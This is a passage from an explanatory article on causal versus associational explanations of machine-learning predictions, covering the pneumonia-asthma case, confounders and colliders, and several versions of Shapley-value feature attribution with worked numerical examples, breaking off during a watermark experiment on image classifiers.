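# Causal and spurious explanations of machine-learning predictions, and how to state their certainty

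## Correlation, causation and the two things an explanation can be about

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is an account of why a model gave a particular output. Most explanations name features, which are the input variables the model uses, such as a patient's blood glucose or a word in a text. Some assign a number to each feature, others describe activity inside a neural network, and language models can write out reasons for their own answers. They account for the prediction, which is the model's output, but readers usually care more about the outcome, the fact in the world that the prediction is about. When a doctor reads that a model rated a patient as high-risk because of low blood pressure, this could mean that low blood pressure led the model to give that rating, that it contributes to the patient's illness, or only that it tends to occur together with the illness. Each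 claim needs its own evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a group of institutions tested machine learning for predicting the risk of death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a less accurate system produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

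The project decided against using the neural networks on patients because they had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and might have learned others that nobody could see. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which had 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths. They trained a model that adds up a separate, visible risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. It had the best accuracy of the five methods they compared, and it also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk as well, two patterns the 1990s team had missed.

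"Asthma lowers the risk" can mean three things here:

- In the hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. This is an association in the data.
- The model's predicted risk falls when somebody enters asthma and leaves the other inputs alone. This is reliance: the model relies on the feature.
- Asthma protects a person who has pneumonia. This is a claim about causation in the world.

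The claims about the records and the model are true. The claim that asthma protects patients is false if it means that asthma helps a patient whose care stays the same, or who gets none. But asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives, so a history of asthma was among the causes of survival in those hospitals, given their admission practices. A causal claim always depends on what else stays fixed, and people easily lose that condition when they shorten the claim to "asthma lowers risk".

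Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, attribute the problem to the question the model was trained to answer. The 1990s researchers wanted to know how likely a patient was to survive at home, but they trained the model to estimate how likely the patient was to survive with usual inpatient care. They openly assumed that the two probabilities would be similar for low-risk patients, but this assumption failed for patients with asthma. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) describes the quantity they wanted slightly differently, as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care.

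Caruana and colleagues proposed repairing their model by deleting the asthma term, or by redrawing it by hand so that asthma added risk. Lasko and colleagues object that this patches a model built for the wrong question. The objection seems right, because every other term in the edited model still describes survival under usual care. Caruana (2017) later came close to the same view in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, arguing that an insurer setting money aside for future treatment should want the lower figure for asthma, but a doctor deciding on admission should not.

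The intensive-care story is also an explanation, and the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. In Caruana's retelling, the doctors said that hospitals "probably" admitted these patients at once, and that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a cohort study of 2,469 people with severe sepsis, found that 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma, although all the patients were critically ill. Extra care may therefore not be the whole reason, though sepsis is a different condition, and hospitals may move asthma patients to intensive care at a milder stage, which would produce the same gap.

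### How things come to occur together

Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, define a cause as something that changes an outcome when it is itself changed. Their example of an association without causation is that people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. Bigger samples and repeated studies would not remove this association, because income and education influence both how many bookshelves people own and how well they care for their teeth. A common cause like this is called a confounder.

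A collider is the reverse of a confounder, a common effect of two variables. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives the example of body weight, which both diet and exercise affect. Even if how much people eat had nothing to do with how much they exercise, the two would go together among people of the same weight, because those who eat more must on the whole burn more off. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with a given value of it, or adjusting for it in an analysis. This removes a misleading association when the variable is a confounder but creates one when it is a collider.

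Selection into a dataset can do this without anyone intending it. Glymour recounts that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests went mainly to the severely ill and to health workers, who tested often because of their exposure. Among people with test results, health workers therefore had milder disease, and working in health care looked protective. Testing was a collider, a common effect of the job and the illness, and the sample contained only people who had been tested. Hospital data are prone to the same problem, which epidemiologists have known for decades as Berkson's bias, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*.

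Sometimes a correlation reflects reverse causation, where the outcome affects its supposed cause. *Assessing causal relationships using genetic proxies for exposures* raises the possibility, for studies of drinking, that people in the early stages of heart disease cut down on alcohol before they are diagnosed. Abstainers then look sicker than they otherwise would. Reverse causation matters for explanations of predictions because the effects of a disease often predict it very well. In an example from CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a tool identifies low blood pressure as the main factor in a prediction of sepsis, although sepsis causes the drop in blood pressure.

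Chance can also produce an association. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a link between moon phase and air quality that appears in one sample but not the next.

None of these quite fits the asthma case. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) uses the term loosely when it calls the hospitals' treatment policy a "confounding factor". Intensive care lies on the path from asthma to survival, which makes it a mediator. It does not cause asthma, as a confounder would. The distinction affects which variables an analyst should adjust for. Exercise prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol, so a study that adjusts for cholesterol as if it were a confounder will make exercise look less effective than it is.

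### Seeing and doing

Researchers draw such structures as causal graphs, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from cause to effect. Most work uses directed acyclic graphs, in which no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. For the pneumonia patients, one arrow runs from asthma to intensive care and another from intensive care to survival. A third runs directly from asthma to survival, because asthma itself lowers the chance of surviving. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. For example, someone who draws no arrow from bookshelves to gum health assumes that bookshelves do not affect gums. Data can contradict some graphs, but data alone cannot prove that a graph is right.

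The graph gives a precise meaning to the difference between observing a value and imposing it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X equals x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone intervenes from outside to set X to x. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes setting X as overriding its natural causes. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X. For example, people in households with ten bookshelves are more likely to have healthy gums. But delivering ten bookshelves to every household would not change anyone's gums, because the delivery removes the arrow from income to shelves.

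The two probabilities can even rank the same two options in opposite orders. Glymour retells a 1986 comparison of kidney stone treatments in which open surgery succeeded in 78.0% of cases and a newer, less invasive procedure in 82.6%. Yet open surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large stones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors had given the newer procedure mostly to people with small stones, which are easier to clear. Knowing only which treatment a patient had, we would predict success more confidently for the newer procedure, but on these figures open surgery is the better treatment to choose.

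Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, arranges causal questions into three levels. For the asthma case, the questions might be as follows.

- Association, P(y | x): among the pneumonia patients in the records, how likely was one with asthma to die?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): if hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, how likely would they be to die?
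- Counterfactual, P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′): this patient with asthma went to intensive care and lived; would she have lived if the hospital had sent her home?

Information from a lower level cannot by itself answer a question at a higher one. Hospital records contain only patients whom doctors treated as they saw fit, so even a million more records would not by themselves show what would happen if treatment were assigned differently. A randomised trial would answer the intervention question but not the counterfactual one, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. Pearl adds that this limit applies to any training objective that refers only to the observed data. A more accurate pneumonia network would therefore have been better at the association question but no better at the other two. Researchers can estimate causal effects from records under further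 assumptions, but this is a separate task from training a predictor.

### The model or the world

Questions about the model are much easier to answer. Anyone with access to it can change "asthma: yes" to "asthma: no", run it again with the patient's other data unchanged, and compare the two predictions. This experiment, which is impossible on the patient, shows how the asthma entry affects the model's prediction.

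Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, builds a classification on this. An explanation is either associative or causal, and it concerns either the model or the phenomenon that the model is meant to capture. Applied to asthma, that gives four questions:

| | About the model | About the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | Do patients with asthma get lower predicted risks? | Do patients with asthma die less often? |
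| Causal | Does changing the asthma entry change the predicted risk? | Would having or not having asthma change the risk of death? |

The two questions about the model are easy to confuse. A model trained without the asthma column could still predict different risks for asthma patients than for other patients, because the pneumonia data also record wheezing. Its predictions would then correlate with asthma, even though the model could not rely on the asthma column.

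Freiesleben ties each cell to a use, with a model of stroke risk as the example. A physician who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features the model attended to, which Freiesleben classes as associations in the model. An insurer worried about customers gaming the system needs to know what changes the output. A scientist looking for unknown predictors of stroke asks about associations in the phenomenon, and a patient who wants to avoid a stroke asks about causes in it. The physician's place is debatable, since she too seems to want to know what changed the output. The patient clearly needs to know about causes in the phenomenon, because the statement "With a body-mass index of 27 instead of 33, the model would have predicted no stroke" may be exactly true even if losing weight would not prevent a stroke.

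Commonly used tools seldom produce explanations that belong in the bottom right cell. Feature attributions, of which Shapley values are the best known, score each feature's contribution to a prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which are causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state and data satisfy even more rarely. *FADO* (2026), which trains a network to estimate the effects of interventions from tabular data, likewise distinguishes features that help predict an outcome from features that would change the outcome if manipulated.

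A model can also rely on a feature that has no association with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a small example in which the outcome is y = z. One feature measures z with interference, x₁ = z + η, and another records only the interference, x₂ = η. Since η is unrelated to z, x₂ alone is useless for predicting y. But x₁ − x₂ equals z exactly, so the best model subtracts x₂ and relies on it heavily. Similarly, you can't infer a person's weight from the weight of their coat, but if they wear the coat on a scale, you have to subtract its weight from the reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes several popular attribution methods for giving such suppressor variables non-zero importance. That importance correctly describes the model, but it misleads readers who take it to mean an association with the outcome.

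### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises from chance or a common cause. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term differently. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers and found that only 12 described spuriousness in causal terms. In 126 papers, a correlation was spurious if it failed to generalise to new data, and in 104 if it was irrelevant to the task. In 80 it was spurious if it could do harm, and in 53 if a human would not use it. A paper could be counted under more than one of these definitions.

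An association is now called spurious either because it does not arise from the feature causing the outcome or because it fails outside the training data. An association can meet the first definition without meeting the second. For example, the height of the tide is correlated with the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable enough to predict tides from. Writers who use the term should therefore say which meaning they intend.

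A correlation with either fault can still be what produced the model's output. Bell and Wang discuss a network that Zech and colleagues trained in 2018 to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The network learned to use a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image in a slightly different position from hospital to hospital. The token has no effect on anyone's lungs, but it influenced the output. CHAI describes a brain-cancer classifier that classified an image correctly by using the eyeball. An explanation that names the token or the eyeball is faithful, meaning that it names what produced the output, and it is useful because the correlation is a bad one. An explanation that named the lung tissue instead would look more sensible but would be false. Calling an explanation "spurious" can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong about the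 model or that the model is using something it should not.

### Certainty about a prediction and about its explanation

A model's predictions can deserve confidence even when a causal reading of its explanations does not. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* by simulating hospital patients, so that they knew every cause in the data. They trained a model on 20,000 of these patients to diagnose kidney disease and tested it on 100,000 others. Given one patient with the disease and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with the disease 80% of the time. It was also well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks matched how often the disease occurred.

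They then computed Shapley values. Insulin was the strongest predictor, although it had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the insulin prescriptions and the kidney disease, but it was not among the model's inputs. Older age raised the risk but appeared to lower it, because the data covered only hospital patients and both age and kidney disease made people more likely to be in hospital. Smoking, a true cause, ranked last because it acted through high blood pressure, which was already an input. The Shapley values described the data correctly, but a doctor who withheld insulin because of them would have harmed patients.

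Checking the predictions did not expose any of this, and could not have. A hospital can score a forecast because it eventually learns whether the patient had the disease, but it never observes the same patient without the insulin. Even for claims about the model alone, a good score does little to narrow down the reasons for a prediction, because many different functions fit the same training data. On the pneumonia records, the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared all scored between 0.84 and 0.86 on the same ranking measure on which the kidney model scored 0.80, and those scores don't show which features each method relied on.

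## Measuring how much each input contributed to a prediction

Feature attribution is the usual way to find out which features a model relied on. It is easy to compute for a model that only adds up terms. If a risk score gives 5 points for a fever and 2 for each decade of age, the fever contributed 5 points. But in most models, the effect of one feature can also depend on others. A fever may add more points for an old patient than for a young one, and then someone has to decide how to divide the extra points between fever and age.

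### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such divisions in 1953, for games in which several players earn a payout together. Suppose the players join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the payout rises when they join. That amount depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every order in which the players could join. In machine learning the players are the features, and the payout is the prediction for one case, measured from the model's average prediction. The Shapley value of feature j is

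φ<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j in a random order. With two features, this probability is 1/2 for each of the two possible sets. The second bracket is what j adds to the prediction when the features in S are already known.

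*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) sets out four requirements that only the Shapley formula meets together. The scores add up to the whole payout, a player who never changes the payout gets zero, two players who always add the same amount get the same score, and a player's score in two combined games is the sum of that player's scores in each. The first requirement explains much of the method's popularity, because it means that a patient's scores add up to the gap between her predicted risk and the average. An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of features, and 30 features have more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of sets, which introduces some sampling error.

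The formula does not specify how to calculate v(S). A model with 46 inputs needs 46 values to produce any output, so each feature left out of S still needs a value.

### What an absent feature does

Suppose we want the prediction for an 80-year-old patient when only her age is known. We could average the model's predictions over the real 80-year-olds in the data. This is conditional averaging:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub> ]

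Or we could take everybody in the data, change their age to 80, leave their other entries alone, and average the predictions. This is marginal averaging:

v(S) = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>) ]

Researchers also call the first "observational" and the second "interventional". The two give the same results when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a minimal example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal in the data. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the two features.

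| Known features | Conditional averaging | Marginal averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the third row. Among real cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ is always 1 as well, so the conditional average is 1. Marginal averaging draws x₁ from all cases and gets 1/2. Each Shapley value is the average of what the feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

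- Conditional: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and φ₂ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4.
- Marginal: φ₁ = ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/2, and φ₂ = ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

Conditional averaging gives half the credit to x₂, a feature that the model never uses. This doesn't violate the requirement that a player who adds nothing gets zero, because that requirement applies to v, not f, and x₂ does add to v. Learning that x₂ = 1 reveals x₁, which raises the conditional average from 1/2 to 1.

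Lundberg and Lee, who created the popular software package SHAP, defined its values by conditional averaging in 2017. They found conditional averages hard to compute, so they used marginal averaging as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average was the right quantity, and that later attempts to get closer to the conditional average made the values worse.

Their argument separates a fact about the world from the entry that stands for it in the program. A patient's age is one variable, and the number in the age field is another. Ordinarily the first causes the second, and all the entries together cause the output. If somebody types 80 into the age field whatever the patient's real age, this cuts the arrow from the real age to the entry. The other entries stay as they were, with all the correlations among themselves. The average output after this intervention is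 therefore the average of f with age set to 80 and the other entries drawn from everybody:

E[ output | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>) ] = E[ f(x<sub>S</sub>, X<sub>rest</sub>) ]

The right-hand side is marginal averaging. We can derive it without knowing how age affects blood pressure, because changing the age entered into the model doesn't change anyone's blood pressure. For the same reason, an "interventional" Shapley value doesn't measure what would happen if the patient herself changed. It measures how much the model relies on an input, averaged over many edits of the inputs.

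### Inputs that cannot occur

Marginal averaging fixes some entries and draws the rest from the whole population, which creates combinations that no real case has. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driving licence. The model had no training data for such combinations, so its output may be arbitrary, but the average still includes it.

A second paper by the same author, *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), shows how much can depend on this. One feature, x₁, can be any number, and the other, x₂, is 1 if x₁ is positive and 0 if it isn't. The outcome rises with x₁, more steeply above zero than below. Let the slopes be 1 and 2, let x₁ follow a standard normal distribution, and consider three models that fit this pattern perfectly:

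| Model | Prediction at (−2, 0) | Output at the impossible input (−2, 1) | Marginal Shapley value of x₂ at (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula x₁ + x₁x₂ | −2 | −4 | +0.30 |
| A decision tree that splits on x₂ first | −2 | 0 | −0.90 |
| A decision tree that never uses x₂ | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The three models make the same prediction for every case that can exist, but x₂ raises the prediction according to the first explanation, lowers it according to the second and has no effect according to the third. Each score is correct for its own model, since the models differ at (−2, 1). That difference seems irrelevant to users, though, because nobody will ever enter that combination.

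One partial remedy is to draw values for the absent features from a narrower group. Rozenfeld tried this on about 680,000 French car insurance policies. Most drivers over 35 have a claims-history score of about 50, but hardly any drivers aged 18 to 23 do, and most of them score near 100. Comparing each driver only with others of the same age avoids most of the unrealistic pairs of age and score. But age then receives no credit for the prediction, because everyone in the comparison has the same age. Rozenfeld restored its share by assuming that age causes the score, which cannot be determined from the model.

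Despite these problems, Rozenfeld prefers marginal averaging and calls conditional averaging fundamentally flawed. For two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values are the average of two sets of scores, one computed as if the first feature caused the second and one as if the second caused the first. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the first assumption gives the features scores of 1/2 and 0, the second gives them 0 and 1/2, and the average is 1/4 each. Conditional averaging therefore treats correlation as causation in both directions, even if neither feature affects the other.

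### Choosing by use

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice of how to turn a model into a Shapley game controversial. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) had already suggested in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither side is right in general, and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for.

Chen and colleagues first consider a bank that turns down loan applicants. An applicant wants to know what in the bank's model led to the refusal, so the explanation should be true to the model. The researchers trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they ranked features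 by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

That result was nearly guaranteed because the model's log odds of default are a weighted sum of the features. In such a model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is β<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>), its weight times its difference from the average, and setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount. The test therefore mostly confirms the algebra, but the algebra is a good reason to use marginal averaging here.

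In the second case, a biologist wants to know which genes determine whether a cancer drug works. The model is only a tool for finding them, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that keeps a few features and drops the others. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one of them and may drop the one that affects the response. Marginal averaging gives no credit to the dropped genes. Conditional averaging shares credit among correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 true ones.

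The biologist may not need conditional averaging, however. Chen and colleagues also fitted an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features, and explained it by marginal averaging. This worked about as well and took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Sharing credit among correlated genes also gives some credit to genes that do nothing, so the ranking provides candidates to test in the laboratory but does not identify causes.

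Conditional averaging can give credit to a feature that is not among the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years in survey data from 25,535 Americans. Conditional averaging also gave credit to body-mass index, which they had left out of the model. They suggest that auditors could use this to detect when a model depends indirectly on a characteristic, such as race, that its builders excluded. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could also find inputs that stand in for the excluded characteristic.

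Chen and colleagues' advice is sound for claims about what a model relies on, and they agree that most explanations are meant to be about the model. But their other label, "true to the data", is too strong, because a conditional Shapley value may not even reflect how a feature is associated with the outcome.

### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a patient who ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrate in the breakfast, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes, Y (1 or 0):

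G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

In this simplified world, 15% of patients have diabetes. C follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise U has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so a patient's breakfast alone is no evidence of whether she has diabetes.

But a good model has to use breakfast. Subtracting the contributions of the baseline and breakfast from a reading such as G = 140 leaves r = G − 85 − 0.4C, which should be near 40 in a patient with diabetes and near 0 in one without. By Bayes' rule, the odds of diabetes are the initial odds, 0.15/0.85, multiplied by e<sup>0.4r − 8</sup>.

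- If C = 60, then r = 31, the odds are about 14 to 1, and the probability of diabetes is 0.93.
- If C = 100, then r = 15, the odds are about 1 to 42, and the probability is 0.02.

A large breakfast explains the high reading, so we don't need to suppose that the patient has diabetes. Glucose is a collider here, so breakfast and diabetes become correlated among patients with the same reading. Breakfast is a suppressor variable, like the coat on the scale.

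To get the Shapley values for the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, we need the probability of diabetes for each set of known features. With nothing known it is 0.150, and with only breakfast known it is still 0.150. With both known it is 0.023. If we know only the glucose reading, the unknown breakfast adds to the noise, and the variance becomes 0.4² × 25² + 10² = 200. The expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, and for a reading of 140 Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.614. Therefore:

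- φ(G) = ½(0.614 − 0.150) + ½(0.023 − 0.150) ≈ +0.17
- φ(C) = ½(0.150 − 0.150) + ½(0.023 − 0.614) ≈ −0.30

The two scores add up to −0.13, the fall from 0.15 to 0.02. They are the conditional Shapley values of an ideal model that always outputs the true probability. A reader who takes them as facts about diabetes would conclude that a large breakfast protects against it. An average breakfast (C = 60) also gets a nonzero score, +0.16 alongside +0.62 for glucose, because learning that the breakfast was average rules out a large one as the explanation for the glucose reading.

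Marginal averaging does not help. For the patient with the large breakfast, it gives about +0.26 for glucose and −0.39 for breakfast, so the misleading score is even larger. We should not expect it to help, because the model does rely on breakfast, even though breakfast does not cause diabetes. Changing C from 60 to 100 in the input while leaving G at 140 lowers the prediction from 0.93 to 0.02.

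The Shapley value describes only the effect of editing an entry in the model's input, which can differ from the effect of changing what the patient did that morning. If the patient with C = 60 had eaten 40 units more, her glucose would also have risen, from 140 to 156, so the remainder would still have been 31 and the prediction still 0.93.

### How widespread the problem is

*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME and integrated gradients alongside Shapley values as methods that credit suppressors. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, while integrated gradients adds up a network's sensitivity to an input along a path from a reference point. In one of the paper's medical examples, a disease is linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs age to interpret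 the reading, and age will look important.

Simple models have the same difficulty. A linear model that subtracts pure interference from a noisy signal has weights of +1 and −1, which make the two inputs look equally important (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*). According to Martin and Haufe, *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark and others, 2025) extended this finding to models that add up one curve per feature. The pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues is largely of this type. A reader can see every curve in such a model but cannot tell from the curves alone whether the model uses a feature because it predicts the outcome or because it removes interference from another feature.

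The usual checks don't detect this either. A common way to test an attribution is to scramble or delete its highest-ranked features and see whether the model gets worse. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses two such tests and finds that both credit the suppressor, because the model does get worse without it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests favour methods that highlight suppressors. That is a fault only if the explanation is meant to concern the outcome, since the tests correctly show that the model relies on the suppressor.

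One remedy is to measure each feature's relationship to the outcome separately. Haufe and others proposed a version of this in 2014 that scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For an ideal model in the breakfast example, that covariance is zero for C, as it should be. Martin and Haufe describe the two 2025 proposals as variations on the same idea.

The trouble is that features can be informative only in combination. Toss two fair coins, and let the outcome be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or. Knowing one coin leaves the probability at 1/2, so each coin by itself scores zero. Together they determine the outcome completely. When the coins differ, each coin's Shapley value is ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − ½) = 1/4, which seems a fair division. (Martin and Haufe use the product of two coins to make this point, but there a single coin is informative,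 since seeing one come up 1 raises the probability that the product is 1 from 1/4 to 1/2.)

### Imposing the context

Martin and Haufe therefore keep the Shapley formula and change how it treats the features that are already known. They call those features the context. Instead of observing the context, they impose it:

I<sub>do(S)</sub>(X<sub>j</sub>) = E[ Y | X<sub>j</sub>, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

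The feature under study is still observed. Averaging these differences with the usual weights gives causal-context Shapley values, or cc-Shapley values. Imposing a value on a collider cuts the arrows into it, so the collider can no longer create a correlation between its causes.

For the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, glucose has the same score as before, ½(0.464) + ½(−0.127) ≈ +0.17. Its context is breakfast, which has no causes in the graph, so imposing a breakfast has the same effect as observing one. The context for breakfast is glucose. If someone sets the glucose level from outside, say with an infusion, the reading no longer carries information about diabetes, so breakfast has nothing to explain away. Both terms in breakfast's score are then zero, so its score is zero.

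The score of zero correctly indicates that breakfast is not associated with diabetes. A feature with no unblocked path to the outcome in the causal graph always gets a cc-Shapley value of zero. But the scores now add up to +0.17, although the prediction fell by 0.13, so they no longer account for the prediction. Someone who saw only these scores would think the model had raised its estimate of this patient's risk. Martin and Haufe openly accept this loss, because the method has to treat the feature under study differently from its context.

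A non-zero cc-Shapley value does not mean that the input is a cause, either. Glucose gets +0.17, but in this example diabetes raises glucose, so lowering the glucose reading would not cure the disease. The method removes only one type of misleading association.

Cc-Shapley values can also correct a wrong sign. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both body-mass index and diabetes raise two measures of blood sugar. The conditional Shapley values for high body-mass index are negative, as if being heavier protected people from diabetes. This happens because a heavier person's weight already explains some of their blood sugar, so diabetes is less likely at a given blood sugar level. The cc-Shapley values are positive. The error in the conditional values is worse than the one in the breakfast example, because body-mass index does cause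 diabetes and the explanation reverses the direction of its effect.

### Other causal versions

Several other versions of the Shapley value use causal knowledge, and they answer different questions.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, explain the model's output while accounting for how the features affect one another in the real world. When they set one feature, any unset features it influences change too. In their example of bicycle rentals in Washington, season affects temperature. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and their model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Marginal Shapley values attribute the two predictions to temperature in nearly the same way. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values assign part of the credit to the season.

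Suppose the model is f = βx₂, x₁ affects x₂, both have mean zero, and the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Marginal averaging assigns zero to x₁ because the model does not use it. Causal Shapley values assign x₁ half of its indirect effect, ½αβx₁, and assign the rest of the prediction to x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are instead correlated only because they share a common cause, causal Shapley values assign zero to x₁. Conditional Shapley values cannot distinguish these two cases because they depend only on the correlation.

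Frye and colleagues introduced asymmetric Shapley values, which count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the same example, x₁ gets the whole indirect effect, αβx₁. Heskes and colleagues point out that this makes the scores unstable. If we assume that the first of the two fair coins comes before the second, the scores change from 1/4 each to 0 and 1/2, even though the first coin has no effect on the second. Martin and Haufe add that when the outcome affects one feature, which affects another, the second feature gets no credit, though it would if the causal arrows were reversed.

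Jung and colleagues' do-Shapley values measure effects on the outcome itself. Every feature, including the one under study, is something to impose.

For the patient with G = 140 and C = 100, and an ideal model, the versions give these scores:

| Version | Glucose | Breakfast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | +0.17 | −0.30 | −0.13 |
| Marginal | +0.26 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Causal | +0.23 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
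| Asymmetric | −0.13 | 0 | −0.13 |
| cc-Shapley | +0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |
| do-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The marginal row shows what the model relied on. The do-Shapley row is for someone looking for ways to prevent diabetes, and it correctly shows none. Despite their name, causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative score, because they explain the model's output, which depends on breakfast. The asymmetric scores give breakfast zero and still add up, but they do so by considering glucose only after breakfast is known, which leaves out that a reading of 140 would be alarming by itself. Someone who reports "the Shapley value" without naming the version could mean any of these.

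The last four rows also require causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues require fairly little of the user, who has to put the features in a rough causal order, such as season before weather, and say whether the remaining correlations within a group come from a common cause or from mutual influence. Martin and Haufe need the complete graph, including the outcome's place in it, and they assume there are no hidden common causes, which they call "typically an oversimplification". For their real example, on signalling proteins in cells, they had a graph from earlier laboratory experiments, but they still dropped three proteins whose connections were uncertain. Few hospitals or banks have such a graph. Images are even harder, because a pixel does not stand for the same thing in every picture.

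The calculation also takes a lot of computing, since it fits two models for every feature in every context. The scores can be no more accurate than the graph. Suppose somebody drew the breakfast graph with an arrow from diabetes to breakfast because they thought people with diabetes eat differently. The scores would not show whether the arrow belonged there.

### Importance without information

The suppressor argument rests on the assumption that attributions at least reflect what the model does with a feature. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for image networks by training them to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs, under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the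 animal. The third had no watermarks.

The first set of networks learned to use the watermark as a clue. Given a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, they scored the dog higher 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common in photographs of both animals. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to all the networks, using the same test photographs with and without the watermark. One of the methods, Gradient SHAP, approximates Shapley values.

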